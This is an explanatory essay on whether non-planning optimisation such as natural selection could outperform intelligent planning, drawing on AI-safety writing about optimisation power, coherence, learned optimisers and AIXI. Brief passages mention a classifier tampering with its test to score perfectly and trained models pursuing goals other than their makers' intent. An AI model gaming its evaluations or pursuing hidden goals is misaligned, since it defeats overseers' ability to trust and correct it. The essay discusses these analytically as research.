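# Whether intelligence has a lower ceiling than optimisation without intelligence

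## What is being compared: intelligence, optimisation and three kinds of ceiling

Optimisation, in the broad sense common in artificial intelligence research and related philosophy, means reliably producing results that chance would almost never produce. Intelligence is one way to do this. An engineer designing a wing starts with a purpose, such as getting an aircraft of a given weight off a short runway, works out how different shapes would behave, and discards most of them without building them. Natural selection is another way. It produced wings in insects, birds and bats without a purpose or a plan. Bodies varied, some variants left more descendants than others, and after very many generations some of those descendants could fly.

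This section compares how far intelligence and optimisation without intelligence could each go at their best. A common assumption is that intelligence could go further, and that natural selection is its slow and clumsy forerunner. The opposing idea is that forming intentions and making plans is one technique among many, perhaps a small fraction of those that could work, and that some process that does neither might have a higher ceiling. No single text sets out this idea in full. Its parts come from biology, the mathematics of search and writing on AI safety, where "intelligence" and "optimiser" have different meanings. With some of those meanings, the question is answered by definition, so the terms need to be defined with particular care.

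### Plans and small targets

Intelligence here means matching an intention to an effective plan. A system that is intelligent in this sense, a planning agent, represents an outcome that does not yet exist and picks a plan because it predicts that the plan will bring the outcome about. To predict this, it needs a world model, which is information inside the system from which the effects of its actions follow. A non-planning optimiser also reliably produces results that rank high on some measure, but it represents neither an intention nor a plan. Natural selection is the standard example. Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best, is another.

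Much of the vocabulary for optimisation comes from the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes it as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Its roughly 10²⁹ atoms could be arranged in an immense number of ways, and almost none of those arrangements would drive. The Corolla isn't optimal, since some arrangements would be faster or safer, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target to get a working car.

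To measure optimisation power, we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and give each one a weight. In a finite list, each outcome can count as one. We then add up the weight of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total weight. This fraction, p, is the chance that a random draw would have done at least as well. Optimisation power is log₂(1/p), in bits, so a one-in-a-million result comes to about 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves p.

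A lock with 20 switches has 2²⁰ possible settings, a little over a million. If only one setting opens it, opening the lock scores exactly 20 bits. A locksmith who reasons about the mechanism, a machine that tries every setting in turn and a child who has the combination written down all get the same score, because the formula includes only the space, the ranking and the result, not the method.

A measure of optimisation that ignores planning is useful for comparing engineers with natural selection, because one that rewarded planning would decide the comparison in the engineers' favour in advance. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky treats human intelligence and natural selection as special cases of optimisation, though only approximate ones because neither has fully consistent preferences.

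### What the bits leave out

Stuart Armstrong, another AI-safety researcher, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) what a million random tries are drawn from. A wing scores astronomically high against random arrangements of atoms, but perhaps only a handful of bits against random picks from a catalogue of wings that already fly, and nothing about the wing determines which baseline to use. Armstrong later gave a simpler example, an agent that wants to print the smallest number it can and so prints zero. That is worth about 33 bits if the printer takes ten digits and about 66 if it takes twenty, though the task is no harder.

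His other complaint is that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem being solved, which seems right. If half of all possible solutions reach 99 per cent of the achievable value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits add almost nothing. Even so, one process can have a much higher ceiling than another in bits and hardly any advantage in lift, money or offspring.

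The score is also a poor guide to sophistication. Another commenter under Armstrong's post compared two puzzles. One is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The other is to find values for the variables in a long logical expression that make it true, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general method. The puzzles can be set so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, and then a calculator that subtracts scores the same as a machine that solves every logical puzzle it is given.

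Mateusz Bagiński points out in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine when to measure the result, so someone has to choose the time. This choice matters a great deal for natural selection, because a lineage can do well for a million years and then die out. Selection also doesn't always supply a ranking. Yudkowsky himself notes that gene variant A can displace B, B displace C, and C displace A, and says that nobody can interpret a process that follows such a cycle as optimising.

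The measure can still compare two processes that work on the same space with the same ranking, baseline and deadline. Under those conditions, the one with more bits did better. Engineers and natural selection seldom meet them, often because they rank designs differently. An aircraft engineer works for airlines that want cheap seats, while natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants.

### Is a bottle cap an optimiser?

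Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, argued that a system does not necessarily optimise for a goal just because the goal does better with the system in place than with it missing or scrambled. A bottle cap passes that test, because it keeps water in a small region that the water would otherwise leave by spilling or evaporating. Filan's liver passes too, since his bank balance would collapse without it, but nobody would say that a liver optimises for money.

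He later found that the definition fails in the opposite direction too. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines himself playing Go, thinking hard and playing well, while the master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he falters. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the test implies that he isn't optimising for a win, even though he is plainly trying to win and having some success.

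Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from physics instead. It defines an optimising system as a whole closed system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states (its basin of attraction) into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A program that computes the square root of two by successive correction qualifies, because it still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites its current guess while it is running. A tree qualifies because it will regrow from a stump. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one changes where they all end up. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because the water begins and ends in the same set of states, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser, because the optimising system is the person together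 with the economy. Flint compares asking which organ does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Flint's definition handles the hard cases well, but it also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimisation. Yudkowsky would exclude most rolling balls. On the LessWrong reference page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, the test is whether supposing a target makes the outcome easier to predict. For example, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without knowing its next move. A ball on a rugged mountain does not steer round pits to reach the bottom, so it's better to predict its path by following the local slope until it gets stuck in one. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition. Dovetail is inclined to include rolling balls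 and treat agents as the more interesting class.

The dispute over definitions affects the comparison. Under a definition as broad as Flint's, nearly all optimisers lack minds, but many of them are systems like a marble in a bowl, which nobody expects to surpass an engineer at design. The serious competitors to intelligence are processes that accumulate improbable structure, above all natural selection.

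### Definitions that make the question disappear

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many different fields with few resources, rather than equating it with raw bits. This definition has clear merits for AI research, but it makes the present question meaningless, because no discovery could count against intelligence. Suppose a process with no intentions or plans beat every human engineer in every field using a tenth of the resources. By this definition, the process would be more intelligent than the engineers, so the best performance would still be credited to intelligence.

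Behavioural definitions have the same effect. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. He wants the definition to be neutral about a system's origin and mechanism, so that psychologists, ethologists and AI researchers can share it. That is a sensible aim for a science of intelligence, but it means that a blind process that behaved well over a wide enough range would count as intelligent, provided it made sense to ascribe goals to it. Such a process could not then be an example of optimisation without intelligence outperforming intelligence.

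Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, by adapting to experience. Under this definition, a system with unlimited time and memory has no need for intelligence, so intelligence cannot be compared with unintelligent optimisation at unlimited budgets.

The question has content only if intelligence requires an intention and a plan. A process could then be general and extremely effective, and use few resources, without being intelligent, and whether any such process exists is an empirical question. Natural selection could be called intelligent in its own way, but one could still ask whether the best optimisers plan. Some AI-safety writers avoid the word "intelligence" altogether for a related reason. LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process* recommends that phrase over "superintelligence"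 in some contexts, because "superintelligence" can suggest something humanlike.

### Three ceilings

"Higher ceiling" is ambiguous as well. Give the lock 60 switches instead of 20, and let each try take one second.

With unlimited time, memory and energy, exhaustive search opens the lock as surely as the best locksmith. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the general point that the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if nobody counts the evaluations, the time or the resources. The space must be finite, and there must be a way to recognise the right answer. What a method can achieve with unlimited resources is its ceiling in principle. Exhaustive search only matches intelligence here, because a planner with the same resources could also try everything.

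The ceiling per resource is the best performance possible with a given amount of time, memory, energy or trials. Trying all 2⁶⁰ settings of a lock with 60 two-way switches, at one per second, would take about 36 billion years, so exhaustive search is hopeless with any realistic resources. Suppose each switch clicks when it reaches the right position. A locksmith who understands the clicks needs about 60 tries, and so does a mechanism that has no representation of a lock but flips one switch at a time and keeps whatever clicks. This is a crude version of natural selection, which also keeps partial successes. The failure of exhaustive search therefore shows that search needs some feedback along the way, but not that it needs a plan.

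Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers use vastly less time and material than a whole biosphere does, though he grants that humans could not yet build a butterfly. He suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. That would require a common unit for years, joules, memory and dead organisms, and there isn't an obvious one. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a defender of the original measure proposed skipping the division and counting only what is achieved before a deadline, so an AI that someone will smash in a year scores zero if it spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search. This gives a score to a particular machine in a particular situation, but not to a method in general.

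The reachable ceiling is the best performance that a real process of design, training or evolution can achieve. For every lock, there is a possible device that sets all 60 switches correctly on the first try, without searching or planning, and no locksmith can open the lock in fewer tries. But to build the device, something must first find the combination, which again means 36 billion years of search. Likewise, an ideal planner may exist as a mathematical object even if no training run ever gets near it. These ceilings are easy to confuse. An argument that the best possible non-planner matches the best possible planner can be sound without showing what any person or process could build.

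### Searching now, or having searched before

The pre-set device is an extreme case of a stored policy, a fixed mapping from situations to actions that a system uses without searching when it acts. Wang calls such systems "instinctive" and includes conventional computer programs and many simple animals among them, because they always give the same problem the same solution. Stockfish, by contrast, examines possible continuations before it moves.

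Watching a system act may not show whether planning went into the result. A chess player who has memorised an opening makes the same moves as one who calculates them at the board, but the memorised moves came from an earlier search by someone else. Whether a system plans when it acts is therefore a separate question from whether the process that made it planned.

| | Acts from a stored policy | Plans when it acts |
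|---|---|---|
| Made by a process without plans | a beaver building a dam | a human engineer |
| Made by a planner | a thermostat | a chess program such as Stockfish |

Trained neural networks don't fit neatly into the table. Engineers plan the training, but the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps, each of which slightly improves a score, and nobody writes the resulting policy. The trained model may also be more than a policy. Filan (2021) interviewed Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about the possibility that a trained model does its own optimisation, for goals that differ from the ones its makers selected it for.

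### Whose achievement is it?

Natural selection produced human brains, and human brains produced aircraft. Does natural selection get the credit for the aircraft?

If a process gets credit for everything its products achieve, planners can never be ahead, because everything human planners have achieved also belongs to the blind process that produced humans. If only whatever acted last gets credit, the people who wrote a chess program get none for its victories. Flint leans towards crediting only the local process in the case of a tree growing in a sealed plot of ground. Natural selection may explain how the seed came to exist, but it is not part of the plot and does not drive the growth. Yudkowsky, writing about Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, separates the programmers' work, which was done once, from the program's work, which began afresh with each game.

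What a planner can make also depends on the work of other planners. A commenter under *Optimization* said he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would probably manage only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was partly why he spoke of optimisation processes rather than optimisers.

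Measuring a contributor by how much worse things get without it can undervalue that contributor. In Filan's Go game, a master is waiting to take over, so removing the player improves the result and the player's good moves get negative credit. A more workable rule is to credit each process with what it added to what was already there, and to count each gain only once. Selection is then credited with the brain, and the brain with whatever it achieves beyond inherited behaviour. According to Yudkowsky, the brain added little for most of the history of life, because what a cat learns is lost when it dies. It added a great deal once people could pass skills on through language and writing.

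The nesting can also be reversed, with planners inside a process that has no plan. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets and evolution as slow outer processes, driven by real results, that keep in check faster inner planners whose judgement may be badly biased. A market, for example, has no plan but bankrupts some of the firms that plan within it. When a market does better than a central planning office, its success can't be credited to non-planning optimisation alone, because thousands of planners contributed much of it.

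This matters most for the reachable ceiling. If we credit a blind process with what the planners it produces achieve, its ceiling is at least as high as that of any planner it can produce, and the way we assign credit settles the comparison. The claim that optimisation without intelligence could go further is therefore worth arguing about only for processes that reach their results without planners inside them, or for the part of a result that planners did not contribute.

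## The argument that intelligence is a small part of the possible designs

One reason to expect optimisation without intelligence to go further is that there is so much more of it. If planning agents fill only a corner of the design space (the set of all possible systems, with some rule for weighting them), it would be a coincidence for the best design of all to lie in that corner. The argument has three steps:

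1. Most possible systems do not pursue a fixed goal by planning. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein provides the main support for this. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal "an extremely strong constraint" on a system, and one that should get harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.
2. Planning is one way among many to be effective. Yudkowsky's treatment of natural selection and human intelligence as two kinds of optimisation implies this. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, adds that evolution has explored only "a tiny and special subset" of possible programs.
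3. The most effective system is therefore probably not a planner. This step is a reconstruction, since none of these writers draws the conclusion.

*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer DragonGod, comes closest to a forum statement of the whole argument, though it mostly concerns the second step. To plan, a system must predict where its actions will lead, which takes a lot of computation and is often impossible. A child who planned for descendants would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of reproducing. Natural selection needed no predictions because it acted on what happened to very many organisms, and it left the child with the simple rule of avoiding things that hurt. DragonGod concludes that much of the work of weighing consequences happens in the outer process that produces a mind rather than in the mind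 itself.

After discussing the post with DragonGod, a commenter accepted that explicit thought is slow and that powerful AIs would probably use rules of thumb for most decisions, except in new situations, where explicit thought works best. Another commenter put evolution's selection on humans at about 75 bits per generation, counting child deaths, competition among sperm and other factors, and thought he could exceed that a thousandfold in a day of programming. The reply was that evolution tests whole organisms in a complex world, which no programmer can do in a day.

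Tooby's evidence supports the argument less than it seems to. He thinks a program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so minds have to be bundles of specialized programs. He also expects a "limitless wealth" of programs that evolution hasn't tried, but he calls these intelligences, and some of them could plan.

### How rare are systems that pursue one goal?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and two colleagues, 2026) puts the rarity claim in mathematical terms. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. It describes the systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss (a score that is better the lower it gets) as "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero if a random draw has no chance of landing in it, even though it has members. For example,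 a line with no thickness has measure zero on a dartboard.

Hägele and colleagues offer this claim as a motivating observation, not a theorem, and whether it is true depends on what counts as optimising. Consider a system of two quantities, where the rate of change of each is a weighted sum of both, giving four weights in total. To follow the steepest path down some loss, the system needs two of those weights to be exactly equal, which has zero probability if the weights are picked at random. If a looser definition is allowed, under which the system only has to bring some bowl-shaped loss steadily down by any route, a quarter of these systems qualify, assuming each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. That share falls quickly as the number of quantities grows, but it doesn't reach zero, so optimisers in this looser sense become very rare without having measure zero. The fall fits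 a remark in Hägele and colleagues' summary of the work that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A bigger difficulty is that the claim is about optimising, not planning. A thermostat, which Sohl-Dickstein treats as highly coherent and unintelligent, pursues one goal without a plan. People, whom he calls "a hot mess", still plan even though they keep changing their goals. Natural selection doesn't belong to the rare set either, according to one of his footnotes, because there is no quantity that it always improves. Peacocks' tails, for example, spread because they helped males to outbreed other males, though they lowered the fitness of the species. So the rare set leaves out most intelligent creatures as well as natural selection, the main rival to intelligence, and the claim can't be used to decide which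 of them has the higher ceiling.

The LessWrong writer RobertM raised a more general objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), quoting an answer from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The objection is that almost every interesting property is measure zero. This is true of producing grammatical English and of doing arithmetic, yet language models do both, because training is not a random draw. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was correct and was the point, since developers have to work hard for nearly any property they want. That is a fair point about how much effort it takes to build an optimiser, but it has no bearing on how well the optimiser performs once built.

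### What the incoherence study measured

The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* ask how AI systems fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might behave inconsistently and pursue no goal at all. Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes have no pattern scores 1.

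They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 and are now well behind the best models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about behaviour relevant to safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Part of this was because hard questions take longer, but even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were much less consistent, though about as accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

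Another experiment bears more directly on whether training can produce an optimiser. The researchers trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let the networks continue from their own predictions. Larger networks ended nearer the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably.

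Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and another has 0.001 and 0.009. The second makes a tenth of the error, but its error-incoherence is 90 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the first. RobertM made much the same complaint. Someone replying on behalf of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and said the team had measured something closer to the consistency of errors across samples. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is partly random, so variance isn't always a fault.

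The experiments followed up a small survey from 2023. Sohl-Dickstein had asked five colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. Within each category, entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence with the second group. The rankers disagreed widely about coherence, and he described the survey as a pilot.

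He also noted that a less coherent system may be more effective. On his rough formula, effective capability is total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the system applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold and the fraction halves, the system is five times as effective. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Gwern Branwen gave the example of amoebas, which may be far more coherent than people but which people kill by the million with bleach and soap, often without noticing. Another commenter proposed defining general competence as intelligence times coherence, and argued that both training and markets select for competence in this sense.

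The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the best system doesn't plan. Its larger models performed better overall, and the study examined their remaining flaws.

### Counting devices

A small device is enough to test whether the rarity of a kind of design implies a limit on its performance. The device has ten switches as inputs and one lamp as output. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings, so a table of 1,024 rows, each with the lamp on or off, describes everything the device does. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

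Suppose the device must compare two numbers, one set by the first five switches and the other by the last five. The lamp must light when the first number is larger and stay off otherwise. This fixes every row, so exactly one table succeeds. An easier task might fix only 100 rows and leave the other 924 free, but even then only one table in 2¹⁰⁰ would succeed, or about one in 10³⁰.

Effective designs are therefore at least as rare as anyone thinks intelligent ones are. Nearly all possible designs are non-planners, but nearly all of those are useless, so the relevant figure is the share of planners among the designs that work.

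The share of all designs that plan doesn't by itself determine whether most successful designs are planners. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in a million plans, and that one planner in a thousand can do a certain task, compared with one non-planner in a trillion. Out of 10¹⁸ designs, a billion planners and about a million non-planners succeed, so successful planners outnumber successful non-planners by a thousand to one. If one non-planner in a million can do the task instead, about a trillion non-planners succeed, and they outnumber the successful planners by a thousand to one. Planners are equally rare in both cases, so the difference comes from how much planning improves the odds of success, which we can learn only by looking at how designs perform.

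As with the memorised chess opening, a table doesn't show whether the device plans. When a task specifies every row of the table, a planner and a stored policy that both succeed reach the same ceiling in principle, and they can differ only in the resources needed to find, build and run them.

### Weighting designs by program length

The count so far gives every table equal weight, though there is no particular reason to do so. A standard alternative in the theory of computation gives more weight to tables that a short program can produce. It weights each table by the chance that a computer would produce it when running a program spelled out by coin tosses. Any particular 200-bit program has a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance of coming up, so if a program of that length can work the lamp correctly, the winning table has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. The change in weighting alone increases the table's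 weight by a factor of 2⁸²⁴, or roughly 10²⁴⁸.

Few tables gain in this way. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ programs of 200 bits or less, so all but a minute fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ tables have no program that short. A typical table has no more pattern than a list of 1,024 coin tosses. So "most possible designs" means patternless tables under one weighting and fairly orderly ones under another. The rarity of intelligence among species raises the same problem, because someone has to decide whether to count species, individuals or biomass.

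Giving shorter designs more weight may well favour planners. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a planner is a compressed version of the policy it carries out. It needs to store only a goal and a way of searching for actions that achieve it, rather than the right action for every situation. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore produce planners.

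Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He pointed out that program length ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is far too slow for all but very short lists. Training a neural network fixes the amount of computation in advance and optimises for the best approximate answer within that limit. Evaluating each option uses computation that could have gone into a better policy. Vendrov expected training to produce a loose collection of rules of thumb, except on problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

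John Wentworth, another AI-safety researcher, answered that Vendrov was describing brute force, whereas skilled problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which help with a very wide range of goals. Vendrov agreed that people work this way, but he would not call it search, because they compare perhaps only a few dozen possibilities. Someone who considers three plans and picks the one they predict will work is still a planning agent, so whether this counts as search matters less for comparing planners with non-planners.

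It is also unclear how strongly training favours short programs. A commenter argued that many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple behaviour than complicated, so training from a random start tends to find something simple. Vendrov replied that this needs further assumptions, because if the model is just a grid of numbers, there is in general no description of its behaviour shorter than the grid.

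Length is therefore a natural way to weight designs when considering the ceiling in principle, where running time is ignored, but it is a poor guide to the ceiling for a given amount of resources.

### Small regions and high points

Even if everyone agreed on how to weight the designs, the proportion that are intelligent would not show how good the best intelligent design is. The summit of Everest is the highest point on Earth, but it takes up almost none of the surface. If planning were unrelated to quality, and one design in a million could plan, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that the best design is a planner. But the two sides disagree about whether planning is related to quality, and the argument has to assume that it isn't.

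Design processes can still end up in a tiny region of the design space, just as a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at a single point at the bottom. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky similarly argues that good designs are improbable relative to a random pick from the design space, but not in an absolute sense. Evolution, training and engineering don't pick designs at random, so the reachable ceiling depends on whether they lead towards planners or away from them.

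### Do capable systems become more rational?

The AI researcher David Krueger coined the term "convergent rationality thesis" for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. A rational system here is one that chooses its actions for their consequences. One commenter pictured the thesis as a landscape that slopes towards this kind of reasoning from every side, but thought the real landscape was probably flat.

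Krueger's example is a program that learns to label images and is scored on accuracy. Some images are ambiguous, so skill alone can't bring its score to 100 per cent. The program could reach 100 per cent by tampering with the test so that every image belonged to one category. A planner that cared only about accuracy would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. On a strong version of the thesis, they would start tampering if they had enough capacity and were under enough pressure.

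Some arguments for the thesis rely on self-correction. Suppose that an agent is perfectly rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. When it designs a successor, it sees no need to build the belief in, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and the flaw disappears. The commenter who proposed this example admitted that it starts from an agent that is already almost completely rational. It therefore supports the claim that nearly rational agents tend to correct their flaws, but leaves open whether systems much further from rationality, such as image classifiers, would also move towards it.

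Krueger suspects that self-improvement can't cross some gaps, just as adding one again and again never gets to infinity. An agent might need to already have a certain kind of rationality to see any reason to acquire it. He adds that random changes followed by selection might carry a system over such a gap, in which case a blind process could reach planners that no planner would have reached by improving itself.

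There is also a mathematical argument. According to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. This might suggest that selection will favour such agents, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, considers the theorem vacuous here. Any behaviour at all maximises some quantity, for instance one that assigns a high value to whatever the system happens to do. (A separate theorem, that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, is harder to dismiss in this way.)

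Shah thinks advanced AI will probably be goal-directed because of what people want. People will use AI to achieve their own goals, and the methods they know for getting useful work out of very capable systems involve giving those systems goals. They could also build tools that aren't goal-directed, and he gives Google Maps as an example. Krueger regards human demand for goal-directed AI as a larger source of risk than convergent rationality, but he wants to treat the two separately. Shah replied that without human demand he wasn't sure what the convergent rationality thesis meant, and that he suspected it was false. Krueger also takes more seriously than Shah the possibility that a fast enough replicator could be dangerous without any rationality.

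Human demand can explain why engineers build planners, but it is weak evidence that planners are the best designs. People may build planners because a goal is easy to specify and a plan is easy to check, and so never explore a part of the design space that contains something better. The ceiling engineers can reach would then depend partly on what customers ask for.

### Is intelligence overrated?

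Other sceptics doubt that intelligence accomplishes as much as people think, and don't rely on counting designs. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post from 2011, attributes much of human progress to luck. Even Einstein, on this view, was lucky to be born after earlier discoveries had prepared the way. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* attributes power to the authority and trust that make other people cooperate. For example, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

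A longer essay on LessWrong criticises "conceptual" intelligence, the kind of thinking that people can put into words, code or mathematics. Its author argues that much of science consists of waiting, since even a perfect mind that needs niobium for its next experiment has to wait for the shipment. He estimates that the number of people who could become physicists has grown at least a hundredfold since the early twentieth century, but this growth has not produced a hundred more theories like general relativity. He also notes that when a king's cleverest son inherits the throne, a million of the king's subjects may be cleverer than the son.

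A commenter answered the point about waiting with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computation can be sped up. If a tenth of the work is something other than thinking, even perfect thinking makes the whole at most ten times faster. This limit is real, but the actual fraction is uncertain. A mind that can consider more strategies may also find a quicker way to get niobium, and mathematics doesn't need any. The limit applies to non-planners too, often more severely. Natural selection has to wait for each generation to grow up, and it can't skip experiments whose results are predictable.

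The example of the king's sons compares people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so it isn't surprising that birth and connections decide who rules. Replies to the essay compared species instead. They quoted Yudkowsky, who wrote that no chief executives are chimpanzees and that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. The essay's author answered that cockroaches and some grasses will probably outlast humanity. That is a serious reply if the measure is how long a lineage survives, but it doesn't address the measure Yudkowsky had in mind, which included footprints on the Moon.

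## Theorems about the best possible performance

Theorists have worked out the ceiling, the highest score that any agent could get with unlimited resources. This addresses how good the best planner could be, which the share of designs that plan doesn't show. The results are exact, but they depend heavily on how much weight each task gets, and their implications for planning aren't obvious.

### A score for any agent

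The best-known score of this kind comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007), which turns an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula. In the paper's set-up, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, a number that is higher the better the agent is doing. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nearly any game or problem fits this pattern. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right.

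The formula covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The coin-toss weighting of switch tables worked in much the same way, but here it applies to worlds instead of designs. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

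Despite its name, "universal intelligence" is a measure of performance, and its formula doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher, even though it doesn't look ahead and Deep Blue searches through millions of continuations.

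Looking ahead does help in some environments. In one, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward that resting would give in the same turn. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, but one that considers only its next reward never does. However, an agent that climbs out of fixed habit, without looking ahead, collects as much reward as the best planner.

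AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit what it has seen, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It plans by working through every possible future in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment.

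A system need not plan to reach the maximum score. Hutter defined AIXI by how it chooses its actions, but the score depends only on the actions, so any system that took the same actions would get the same score.

AIXI also performs best only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Answering yes wins the note, except that anyone who says yes to the thirteenth gets shot. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then and will say yes, while a less intelligent player who missed it might say no and survive.

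### Is intelligence bounded?

If there is a highest score, an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs keep designing more intelligent AIs, would seem to have a limit. Hutter (2012) examined this with games in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an agent that never lost would be as intelligent as possible, and a faster computer wouldn't improve it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. In games like chess and Go, players can keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it.

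Whether that counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. If perfect chess scores 1, a program can improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, gaining less each time. If the scale is instead 1/(1 − score), those scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, and there is no upper limit. Hutter found the first scale more plausible, but he also pointed out that a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives, as a split second decides a race.

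He doubted that people are already close to the maximum but said he couldn't rule it out. He noted that seemingly irrational behaviour has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the right goal.

Some of this ceiling comes from the definition. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights, so no agent could score above 1. The theorem therefore can't show a limit on what an agent could do in the physical world, where the benefits of being cleverer need not be bounded in this way.

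### The choice of reference machine

The same program may take 50 bits to describe on one computer and 500 on another, so the formula must specify a particular computer, called the reference machine. For many purposes the choice is harmless. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the task is only to predict a sequence, a bad choice causes a limited number of extra errors, after which the predictions are accurate.

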